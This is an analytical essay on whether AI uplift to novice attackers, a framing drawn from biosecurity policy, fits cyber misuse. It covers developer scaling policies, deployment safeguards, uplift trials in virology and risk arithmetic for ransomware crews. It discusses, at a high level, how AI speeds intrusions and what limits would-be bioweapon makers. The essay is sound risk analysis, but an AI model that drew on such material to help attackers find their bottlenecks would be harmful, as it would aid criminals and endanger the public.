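# Why the novice-attacker model fits cyber misuse less well than biological misuse

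## Novice uplift and where the idea came from

Companies that build large AI models have to judge how much harm people could do with each new one. Since 2023, they have often done this by asking how much the model would help a novice do something terrible. Concerns about biological weapons shaped this question. Developers now ask it about cyberattacks too, where unskilled attackers are a less obvious concern.

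A person with an undergraduate science degree who has never grown a virus would very likely fail if she tried to make a dangerous pathogen on her own. She can follow the published literature, but much of what she lacks is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions convey poorly. An AI model that could help her get past her mistakes would add her to the small number of people who can start an outbreak, and it would do the same for every other graduate who asked.

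A ransomware crew is a criminal group that breaks into companies, encrypts their files and demands money for the key. The crew already knows how to get in, but only a few members can run an intrusion, and each intrusion takes so much of their attention that the crew handles only a few companies at a time. They don't need a model to teach them hacking, but they would benefit greatly from one that wrote their scripts, searched the stolen files and kept several intrusions going while they slept.

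### The basic terms

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with other available tools. The graduate would get novice uplift, which lets someone without relevant expertise do what previously required it. The crew would get capacity uplift, which lets already skilled attackers hit more targets, or attack faster, with the same people. Such a crew is a capacity-limited attacker, meaning it has the skill to succeed but too little time, staff or money to launch more attacks.

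Papers define "uplift" differently. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) lists "capability uplift" (better cyber skills, so that more people can launch sophisticated attacks) separately from "throughput uplift" (attacks at greater scale and speed). Throughput uplift means the same thing as capacity uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) instead uses "capability uplift" for the ability of AI systems to perform complex research tasks faster and with less need for human expertise. Because that definition covers gains in both speed and competence, a report that a model "provides uplift" may not make clear which of them an attacker would get.

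Which gain matters depends on the attacker's binding constraint, the shortage whose relief would most improve the attacker's results. The graduate's constraint is probably know-how, while the crew's is the working hours of a few skilled people.

Analysts usually look for such shortages along the attack chain, the sequence of steps from choosing a target to causing the harm. A common version for network intrusions, from the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, has seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and carrying out the attacker's goal. Rodriguez and colleagues search this chain for bottlenecks, meaning stages that pose significant hurdles for the attacker. Some stages are hard without being the main thing that holds an attacker back. Experts who contributed to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI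 Misuse* (2025) judged that running malicious code on a victim's machine is not typically the major bottleneck for mid-level criminal groups, so help with that step alone would probably be of little use to them.

A binding constraint can also be something that slows every stage at once, such as a shortage of skilled operators, and a search for the single hardest stage can miss it. Rodriguez and colleagues partly guard against this by considering time and scalability, as well as knowledge, when they assess what each stage demands of an attacker.

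### What uplift is measured against

Uplift is a difference, so it can only be measured against a baseline. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that measuring it for biological and chemical misuse requires an explicit comparison, such as comparing similar users who have AI assistance with those who use conventional sources, and that the result depends on the task, the users, the model and the baseline.

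The AI developer Anthropic has published its baseline and has since changed it. In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, Anthropic (2023) measured risk against what people could do with search engines and textbooks. It deliberately left out other companies' language models, arguing that a rival's dangerous model does not make a second one acceptable and that counting rivals' models would start a race to the bottom.

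A year later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) compared full access to the model with "2023-level online resources" for weapons of mass destruction. The comparison assumes attackers who have funding and up to a year to work, but no specialised expertise at the start. Anthropic conceded in a footnote that the comparison is hard to make in practice, and explained that it wanted to know how much risk the current generation of models was creating relative to the world of 2023.

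A fixed baseline of this kind gives a different result from the ordinary definition. A new model might show large uplift over the internet of 2023 but hardly any over the models available the month before. Both numbers would be correct, since the first measures how much AI as a whole has changed the risk and the second measures how much this release adds.

In 2023, Anthropic sketched an experiment suited to novice attackers. It would give the model to some people with about the expertise of real attackers, withhold it from others, and measure the difference in success. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports a study of nearly this form. Novices worked on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest, using either language models or only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

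*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recounts an earlier OpenAI evaluation with 100 participants, which found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically non-significant gain over internet access. The two studies used different tasks and models, so they don't contradict each other. The newer study was also "in silico", meaning it took place on a computer, so its fourfold gain was in answering questions and solving problems. It didn't test lab skills such as keeping a cell culture alive.

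This design would measure uplift poorly for the ransomware crew. If skilled intruders attempt a task they can already do, most will finish it with or without a model, so the measured uplift in completion will be close to zero. The gain would appear only in how many tasks each group completed in a week or how many people each task required.

Cyber novices can use ready-made attack software, which has no close equivalent in biology. Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* describes "script kiddies", people with little understanding of computers who attacked with tools that others had written. As those tools spread, the number of potential attackers grew, well before language models existed. The fair baseline for novice uplift in cyber is therefore an unskilled person who already has such tools. The same essay describes AI as dramatically enlarging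 the pool of attackers, but notes that the systems all work better for skilled users.

### Why the question began with biology

Anthropic's framework drew on biology from the start. The company loosely modelled its "AI Safety Levels", a set of increasingly strict precautions, on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous biological materials. Anthropic named bioweapons as its first area of effort and promised to work with cyber experts later. It expected the danger to come first from non-state attackers, including hacker groups, terrorists and industrial spies, and deferred dealing with the ten or so non-state groups that have state-level resources.

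The 2023 test was nonetheless broad and did not require the attacker to be a beginner. A model would need stricter precautions if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse "by proliferating capabilities, lowering costs, or enabling new methods of attack". The ransomware crew, for example, wants lower costs.

Anthropic made the novice attacker explicit in October 2024, when it replaced the broad test with specific capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. It set the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at the ability to significantly help people "with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic reasoned that such a model could greatly increase the number of people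 able to cause this sort of damage, and that there was "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities".

The argument about numbers is that few people want to kill thousands of strangers, few could make a pathogen that would do it, and even fewer belong to both groups. That small overlap has probably protected the world more than any law has. A model that gave the skill to anyone with a science degree would remove one of these two limits without making anyone more malicious.

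More attackers would not necessarily mean more deaths if vaccines, surveillance and treatment improved as fast as the number of attackers grew, but Anthropic saw no clear reason to expect these defences to keep up.

Neither reason applies unchanged to cyber misuse. There are already many skilled intruders, and many of them have the ordinary motive of making money. Much cyber work is also dual-use, meaning it can serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Someone who finds a flaw in a program may intend to exploit it or to fix it.

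The same 2024 Anthropic policy that gave the novice standard its clearest justification did not extend the standard to cyber. The company put cyber operations on a watch list without setting a threshold. It described the worrying ability as one that would "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", and did not specify how skilled the attacker would be. It also allowed that capabilities on the list might turn out not to need stricter safeguards, for example because defenders could use similar capabilities. Anthropic had found no such possible benefit to defence in the case of weapons of mass destruction.

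The novice did not remain the only attacker of interest in biology either. By the following spring, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had a further threshold for capacity uplift in biology, covering models that substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes with expert teams, including by speeding up what those teams already do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the "basic technical backgrounds" wording for known kinds of chemical and biological weapon and treats novel ones separately, with a well-resourced team as the attacker. Biologists gain from AI much as other skilled people do. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, relevant experts are more likely to get speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting than new foundational competence. The difference between biology and cyber is therefore one of degree, and depends on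 which shortage limits most of the attackers who matter.

Cyber policies did eventually adopt the novice-attacker model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, found that its members' frameworks were converging on two cyber thresholds. A model meets the first if it can help people with limited cybersecurity expertise conduct sophisticated attacks, and the second if it can carry out a whole attack without human intervention. The Forum said this parallels the thresholds in other domains, but a parallel is weaker evidence of borrowing than a documented link. Some firms may have arrived at the novice threshold on their own, since people in computer security have long worried about teenagers with powerful tools.

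### What safeguards do

Once a model crosses a threshold, the developer's policy calls for stronger security against theft of the model and stronger deployment safeguards, which limit misuse of the model once it is deployed. These safeguards come in four kinds.

- **Trained refusals:** the developer trains the model to turn down requests for harmful help.
- **Classifiers:** separate automated systems check requests or answers for prohibited content or activity, often quickly enough to block an answer while the model is still producing it.
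- **Account monitoring:** the developer examines what users have been doing, more slowly and in more depth, and can close accounts or alert the authorities.
- **Access rules:** the developer decides who may use which abilities, for instance by opening sensitive ones only to customers it has vetted.

In 2023 Anthropic listed four safeguards: refusal training, classifiers, action against misuse by individual customers, and tiered access. In October 2024 it described a plan to layer them, with access controls outermost, then real-time classifiers, then slower monitoring by more capable models, and finally a rapid response to newly discovered jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions). It wrote that it was designing these layers to prevent severe misuse "particularly in relation to" chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear technologies.

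Screening individual requests works fairly well against a biological novice, because she lacks knowledge, has to ask for it, and may reveal her intent through her questions. A ransomware crew can ask for ordinary things, such as a script that copies files or a summary of a long document, and the harm comes from what the crew does with a large number of the results.

### The claim in two parts

One argument that the novice model fits cyber less well is that the binding constraints differ. Most would-be biological attackers lack skill, while the cyber attackers who do much of the damage have skill but too few people. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) provides part of the case for this. Making a new bioweapon requires access to a physical or virtual laboratory, whereas an attacker can launch a cyberattack from a laptop. Skilled people have had to carry out most of the cyber attack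 chain, so AI that does their work could greatly increase the number of attacks.

If skilled operators are scarce, a substitute for them helps both a crew that has three and wants thirty and a beginner who has none. The two effects are hardest to separate for agents, which are AI models connected to tools that carry out many steps with little human direction. An agent good enough to run an intrusion alone would offer both novice uplift and capacity uplift, and the question would then be which group gains more from it.

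The direct evidence from early 2025 comes from Rodriguez and colleagues, who drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and tested an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges. The model solved 11 of them, including only one of the 12 rated hard. The researchers concluded that AI at that time mainly increased attackers' capacity, making them faster and letting them work at larger scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities. A model that weak was unlikely to give attackers such abilities, so the finding is a poor guide to what far stronger models offer a beginner.

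The other claim is that safeguards have inherited a focus on the wrong attacker, so developers trying to stop people who lack knowledge will tend to miss people who lack time and staff. The Frontier Model Forum lends this some support. It reports that its members' frameworks mostly concern low-skilled actors and generally do not discuss thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced ones, though it adds that skilled actors may be able to do the greatest harm. But a threshold mainly determines when a developer turns safeguards on. Once they are on, a classifier that blocks requests for ransomware code blocks them for experts and beginners alike, whichever group the developer had in mind.

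## How the limiting constraint decides what AI adds

Whether AI does more harm through novices or through skilled crews is partly a matter of arithmetic. Risk analysts usually estimate the harm from a type of attack by multiplying four quantities:

expected harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

They calculate this separately for each group of attackers, because a ransomware crew and a bored teenager differ on all four quantities, and then add the results. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* does this for nine kinds of cyberattack and reports the total in dollars a year. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, merge the first two quantities into a yearly number of attacks and apply the same formula to cyber and biological misuse. In both papers, AI's contribution is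 the harm with AI minus the harm without it.

Novice uplift raises the success rate of a large group that now nearly always fails, while capacity uplift raises the number of attempts by a group that already succeeds fairly often. The four quantities multiply, so the value of raising one depends on the size of the others.

The chance of success is also a product, because an attack with several necessary steps works only if every step works. Analysts therefore multiply together the chance of each step, given that the earlier ones worked. If a novice has a 0.3 chance at each of six steps, her overall chance is about 0.0007. If AI raises her chance at five of those steps to 0.9, her overall chance rises to about 0.18. But if she has only a 0.01 chance at the sixth step and AI can't help with it, her overall chance stays below 0.01 however much AI helps with the other five.

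A calculation that assumes one route of attack will understate the risk when there are alternatives. An intruder who can try both a phishing email that works 20% of the time and a software flaw that works 30% of the time has a 44% chance of getting in, if the two are independent. Anterola and colleagues point out that biology has alternatives too, since there are several ways to obtain a pathogen and several ways to release it.

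### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 skilled crews each attempt 10 intrusions a year and succeed 30% of the time. Together they succeed 3,000 times a year. If AI doubles their attempts and changes nothing else, they succeed 6,000 times.

Suppose there are also 10,000 novices who each make 5 attempts a year, with a success rate of 0.001. Together they succeed 50 times a year. If AI makes each attempt ten times as likely to succeed, they succeed 500 times a year. That gain of 450 is much smaller than what the crews gained by doubling their attempts.

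| Case | Attempts a year | Success rate | Successes a year | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crews without AI | 10,000 | 0.3 | 3,000 | |
| Crews with doubled attempts | 20,000 | 0.3 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Novices without AI | 50,000 | 0.001 | 50 | |
| Novices, slightly better | 50,000 | 0.01 | 500 | 450 |
| Novices at break-even | 50,000 | 0.061 | 3,050 | 3,000 |
| Novices, much better | 50,000 | 0.1 | 5,000 | 4,950 |

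The two effects are equal when 50,000 × (p − 0.001) = 3,000, where p is the novices' new success rate. That gives p = 0.061, or about one success in 16 attempts. Novices at that level would still be far worse than the crews, but they would add as much harm as doubling everything the crews do. So whether AI mainly helps skilled attackers depends on how good novices become, and the answer could change from one generation of AI models to the next. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (April 2025) judged that AI could speed up practitioners but was often too unreliable to help low-skilled people substantially. That judgement would put novices near the 0.01 row, but it concerned much weaker systems than today's.

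The break-even point also depends on the other numbers. With 100,000 novices instead of 10,000, it falls to 0.007. If each success by a crew costs the victim ten times as much as a novice's, the break-even point rises to 0.601, so novices would have to succeed twice as often as the crews do now.

Cyber losses are probably very unequal. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) describes cyber harm as highly skewed, with a small fraction of attacks causing a disproportionate share, and offensive risk as often concentrated among a smaller number of highly capable attackers. This favours the view that capacity uplift matters more.

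Anterola and colleagues' findings seem to point the other way. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a restricted set of users in April 2026, would add about $68 billion a year in cyber harm. About 73% of that would come from their two lowest tiers of attacker, who rely on phishing, business email fraud and off-the-shelf malware. They acknowledge that these tiers dominate because of their choice to fit the baseline to a total of $500 billion a year in global cybercrime damage, a figure uncertain by a factor of ten.

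Even if the split is right, these low-tier attackers aren't the novices in the example, because many of them already make money. Someone with little technical skill who sends a million scam emails may be limited by capacity, as a ransomware crew is, so an attacker's skill level doesn't determine the limiting constraint.

Some evidence goes against the idea that AI mainly adds attempts. In the nine scenarios of *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor to the change in harm, and AI didn't consistently help either low-skilled or high-skilled attackers more. The estimators gave sensible reasons why attempts might not rise much, including a greater risk of detection by law enforcement and a lack of infrastructure.

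I would not put much weight on this, because language models simulating experts supplied the estimates for eight of the nine scenarios. In the one scenario that human experts also estimated, ransomware against small firms, the simulated experts gave figures up to 70% lower for quantities such as the number of attackers. Attempts per attacker is a similar quantity, so the method may well understate capacity uplift. It may also understate the growth in the number of attackers, so the ranking could still hold.

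### One catastrophe or many moderate losses

Hardly any biological attackers already succeed. Anterola and colleagues put the base rate of successful sophisticated biological attacks in the modern era at effectively zero. Doubling the attempts of people who never succeed produces no successful attacks, so capacity uplift adds little unless the attacker is something like a state weapons programme.

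For comparison, suppose 20 people a year try to start a pandemic, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and a success would kill a million people. The expected toll is 2,000 deaths a year, but the toll in most years would be zero, because an attempt would succeed only about once in 500 years. If AI raises each person's chance to 1 in 1,000, the expected toll rises to 20,000 deaths a year, and an attempt would succeed about once in 50 years. Most people would see no evidence of this tenfold increase in danger for several decades.

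Cyber harm is easier to observe than biological harm. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, an average of about $19,000 per complaint. Anterola and colleagues treat that total as a lower bound, since many victims never report. They also argue that analysts can use breach reports and other data to correct cyber estimates, but can't check biological estimates against attacks that haven't happened. A developer can therefore learn from early cyber misuse in a way that would be reckless with pathogens.

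California's AI safety law, SB 53, also treats the two kinds of harm differently. It concerns catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An AI model that enabled 50,000 extra thefts of $20,000 each would cause $1 billion in total damage, but no single theft would come close to that threshold.

An attack that shut down a power grid in winter would look much more like the biological case than most cyberattacks do, with few attempts, a low chance of success and an enormous loss. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* acknowledges that its method captures such rare, extreme losses poorly because it relies on experts' estimates of average damage. The paper suggests that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds some amount. For attacks like the grid shutdown,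 a small increase in the chance of success can matter more than a large increase in the number of ordinary intrusions.

### Speeding up the wrong step

Capacity uplift raises an attacker's output only if it relieves the limiting constraint. Imagine a ransomware crew that each month can identify 40 vulnerable companies, break into 10 and handle ransom negotiations with 4, so it completes 4 extortions. If an AI model let the crew break into 100 companies, it would still complete only 4. If a model instead made negotiation five times as fast, the crew could negotiate with 20 companies a month, but it would complete only 10 extortions because it could still break into only 10 companies.

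*Constraint Migration* (Phetmanee, 2026) proves that, in general, the throughput of a process with a series of stages equals the capacity of its slowest stage. Speeding up any other stage adds nothing, and if two stages tie for slowest, both have to improve. The proofs are simple, and the paper offers no empirical test. Real crews can also move people between jobs, so a tool that saves time on break-ins might free someone to negotiate.

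Phishing may have been limited by something other than the work of writing emails. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, note that people might have expected phishing to surge after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, since it could write fluent emails for almost nothing. The FBI saw no notable increase in reports in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom's free domain name programme.

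If that explanation is right, losing free web addresses hurt phishers more than AI-written emails helped them. Lukošiūtė and Swanda conclude that writing the emails is probably not the bottleneck, though they acknowledge that criminals may have been slow to adopt the tools. Their evidence is also old, and it concerns AI that helps with one step of phishing. An agent that registered the domains, built the fake login pages and answered the victims could have a very different effect.

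### The ceiling on partial automation

Now suppose that the binding constraint is the time of skilled operators, as it is for the crews in the worked example. How much could AI multiply their output? Amdahl's law, a rule from parallel computing, gives an upper limit. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies it to people working with AI agents. If a share p of the work can go N times faster, the whole job speeds up by

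1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/N)

As N grows, p/N shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1 ÷ (1 − p). At 80% automation the limit is 5, and at 90% it is 10.

If an intrusion takes 100 hours of an operator's time and AI takes over 90 of them, she can handle ten intrusions in 100 hours instead of one. A faster AI model wouldn't raise that number, because each intrusion would still need 10 hours of her time.

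A range of 80–90% is realistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites Anthropic's report on an espionage campaign, in which an attacker had automated 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion. But a share of effort isn't necessarily a share of human hours. If AI issued 90% of the commands and the remaining decisions still took an operator 30 hours out of 100, the speedup would be at most 3.3 times.

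Supervision lowers the limit further. Liang counts the time people spend specifying tasks, breaking them into pieces, checking the results and fixing errors. If this work adds 5 hours to the 10 the operator still spends on each intrusion, she can handle fewer than seven intrusions in 100 hours. Liang argues that as long as a fixed share of decisions needs a person, human effort grows in proportion to the work, and better agents only make the proportion smaller. This result follows from the paper's assumptions, and its simulations rely on the same assumptions, so neither measures what happens to real workers, let alone criminals.

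The limit rises steeply as automation nears completion, from 20 at 95% to 100 at 99%, and with full automation the operator's time sets no limit. Liang expects human effort to fall away where software can check the result, as with code that comes with tests. Parts of an intrusion can be checked this way, because a stolen password either works or doesn't. Attackers can also abandon any target that needs human attention, while a company's own engineers usually can't abandon the tasks that need it. So the limit is probably much higher for a crew that keeps only easy targets than for one that takes targets as they come.

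In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI systems couldn't reliably carry out long attack sequences, because they lost track of what they were doing and failed to recover from simple errors. AI systems have improved quickly at this since then. According to Anterola and colleagues, no model from before 2026 had completed a particular 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, and Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. Simulated networks are easier to attack than defended ones, but it now seems unsafe to assume that a person must always do a tenth of the work. Anterola and colleagues also write that with full autonomy, the number of attacks may come to depend more on what AI can do than on how many attackers there are.

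The comparison in the worked example changes a lot once it includes the limits. If each of the 1,000 crews makes 5 to 10 times as many attempts at the same success rate, they add 12,000 to 27,000 successes a year. Novices who still made 5 attempts each would need a success rate between 0.24 and 0.54 to match that.

But novices would probably make more than 5 attempts, because an agent that does 90% of a crew's work would also save a novice time. If AI multiplies both groups' attempts by ten, the break-even success rate falls to 0.054, slightly below where it started. The case for worrying mostly about skilled crews is therefore strongest for AI that helps competent people work faster but still needs their judgement, and weaker for agents that can supply that judgement themselves.

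### What the formula leaves out

All of these calculations assume that defenders don't adapt. Doubling the crews' attempts adds 3,000 successes only if their success rate stays at 0.3. A crew that uses the same trick on twice as many companies gives defenders twice as many chances to notice it and fix the flaw. If the rate fell to 0.15, the doubled attempts would produce no additional successes.

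Defenders have AI too, and Phetmanee shows that the ratio of attackers' throughput to defenders' rises only when attackers' throughput grows by the larger factor. Anterola and colleagues leave AI-assisted defence out of their main estimate but test its effect separately. If it cancelled 75% of the added harm from their two lowest tiers of attacker, the yearly total would fall from about $68 billion to $31 billion. They judge defensive AI to be most mature against attacks from those tiers, but cite no measurement for this.

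Criminals have reason to start with victims who are rich, poorly defended or both, so later victims are likely to be poorer or harder to break into. In the ransomware scenarios of *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, AI greatly increased successful attacks on small companies but only modestly increased those on large ones. The pattern was less clear in the infrastructure scenarios, where the number of attackers grew more for large facilities but successful attacks grew more for small ones.

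Breaking into a network doesn't by itself make money. Initial access brokers are criminals who steal login details and sell them, and much of the harm happens only after a buyer uses them. If ransomware crews already have more stolen logins than they can use, brokers who double their output may mostly drive down the price. The crews also need victims who will pay and a way to launder the money. Spies don't need their victims to pay, but someone still has to make sense of what they steal.

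## What limits a would-be biological attacker

Someone who wants to start an epidemic has to learn what to make and how to make it, get the materials, do the laboratory work, and release the result in a way that infects people. People who worry about novice attackers assume that expertise is the limiting factor, so a beginner with good enough advice could manage the rest.

Some of the expertise a biological attacker needs is tacit knowledge, which, according to Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge*, includes the muscle memory and sense memory that delicate laboratory procedures require. An experienced technician can often see at a glance that her cells are unhealthy, while a beginner who has read an accurate description of unhealthy cells may still not recognise them. Olvera argues that people learn such things from hands-on mentors. If she is right, a language model should help beginners much less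 with laboratory work than with theory.

### Past weapons programmes and attackers

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of biological weapons, argues that developing them has been slow and expensive, and has rarely given states or terrorists what they hoped for, however much they spent. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* cites her 2014 work on this point. She considers the lack of people with specialised knowledge the greatest barrier. Living organisms are sensitive to their surroundings and to how people handle them, so a method that works in one laboratory may fail in another.

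Revill and Jefferson, who study tacit knowledge in biological weapons programmes, argue that information technology has already weakened parts of that barrier. A video, for example, can show a movement that a written protocol can only describe.

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had tried biological weapons first. It had money, laboratories and members with graduate degrees in the sciences, but its biological attacks killed nobody. In 1993 it spread anthrax over part of Tokyo, but the strain was harmless. The cult may not have realised it had the wrong strain, so it is hard to say whether that attack failed for lack of knowledge or lack of materials.

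In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a senior researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. He died in 2008 before any trial, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the spores came from.

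If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins mailed the 2001 anthrax letters, the attacker who succeeded was a professional, which fits the idea that expertise matters. But Ivins also had a laboratory and legitimate access to anthrax, so we can't tell from his case which advantage mattered most. Aum Shinrikyo's failed biological attacks suggest that graduate degrees aren't enough.

### A trial in a real laboratory

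By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was outscoring 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Nobody knew how much this would help a beginner in a laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which employees with no experience of such work attempted a standard exercise with bacteria. The paper suggests that the main barrier for untrained people is often a lack of skill rather than knowledge. But studies of this kind had generally been very small or very short.

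In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a much larger trial, which they ran in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 access to the internet alone.

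Both groups worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Using a harmless virus, each participant worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much AI could help a beginner whom those classifiers didn't block.

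The researchers' preregistered main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from about 0.25 to 2.6, so the result doesn't rule out a substantial benefit.

The tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, while a panel of subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people in the internet group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

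The researchers afterwards devised an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 85% that AI helped at all. This is weaker evidence than the main result would have been with more successes, because researchers who choose an analysis after the fact have more freedom to find an effect.

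AI seems to have helped beginners most with cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), a task most participants could already do. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. Very few participants completed the whole core sequence, mainly because they got stuck assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The exception was finishing the DNA assembly, for which the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Gains at the easier steps therefore rarely led to a completed sequence.

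The cell culture result is also some evidence against the argument from tacit knowledge. The researchers expected the task to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the participants who had only the internet taught themselves to do it. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which fits Revill and Jefferson's view that technology can convey some of what once required a teacher.

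Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and tested each task separately, so their trial can't show whether a beginner could set up a laboratory, obtain the materials and carry out the whole process. It also didn't cover release. Participants may have succeeded less often than they would have under realistic conditions, because they couldn't ask anyone for help, could work only during the sessions, and had less reason to persist than a determined attacker.

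### Answering questions on a computer

The fourfold gain in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* came from two small groups of beginners. Ten people with backgrounds such as English, philosophy and political science answered multiple-choice and written questions over two months. They alternated between having access to language models and having only the internet, so the researchers could compare each person's results with and without the models. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and some programming experience did longer coding and problem-solving tasks, usually one per person.

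The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, equivalent to accuracy rising roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%. That is a large gain because the questions were hard even for specialists. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems, beginners scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts using the internet scored 22%. Beginners with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

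The exception among the eight sets of tasks was a long virology problem, on which beginners scored 58% without AI and 53% with it, a difference too small to mean much. The researchers had given all participants the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed most of AI's advantage. If so, much of AI's benefit to beginners on the other tasks may have come from help finding and understanding the right sources. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this problem, so the result is weak evidence either way.

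Two other findings suggest that a capable attacker could do better than these participants. The models often scored higher on their own than beginners did using them, so the beginners weren't getting all they could from the models. About 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

### Why the two results are compatible

The two studies used much the same generation of models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the difference between the results probably doesn't come from the AI. A test question only requires a written answer. In the laboratory, the beginner also has to carry out the answer correctly, and the next step depends on both the answer and how well she carried it out. A wrong answer that would lose one mark on a test may waste several days in a laboratory, and a beginner often can't tell which of her steps went wrong.

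The gap between the studies may also be narrower than their main results suggest. The laboratory trial was too small to detect a moderate benefit, and its best estimate for a typical task, 1.42, is positive. So the studies differ more on the size of the gain than on whether it exists.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) argue that bad advice explains part of the rest of the gap, which might otherwise be attributed to beginners' lack of manual skill. They and colleagues at the non-profit SecureBio and the research institute RAND reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models for the DNA assembly task, which begins with choices that a person can make entirely at a computer.

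The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people began their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

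Rodriguez, Mak and Admans acknowledge that the people with the wrong plan might have failed at the bench anyway. The people who planned correctly may also have been more careful in general, in which case their 41% success rate overstates how well the others would have done with a workable plan. Manual skill still mattered, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. SecureBio researchers also worked on the computer-based study that found a large gain, so they aren't neutral about what the laboratory trial means, but their count comes from what participants wrote down at the time.

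The reanalysis matters because AI developers can correct a model's bad advice much more easily than a beginner's poor manual skills. According to Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. They expect a new trial could find more uplift. The 2025 result supports the view that expertise limits beginners, but it is a poor guide to how long that limit will last as AI improves.

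### Whether beginners are the right people to worry about

Critics argue that focusing on novices is a mistake even in biology, because an expert knows what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, and so should benefit from a better model well before a beginner does. Developers who wait for beginners to succeed in trials may therefore miss the period when the model already helps people with more training. The historical cases support the critics, since Aum's scientists had degrees and Ivins was a professional.

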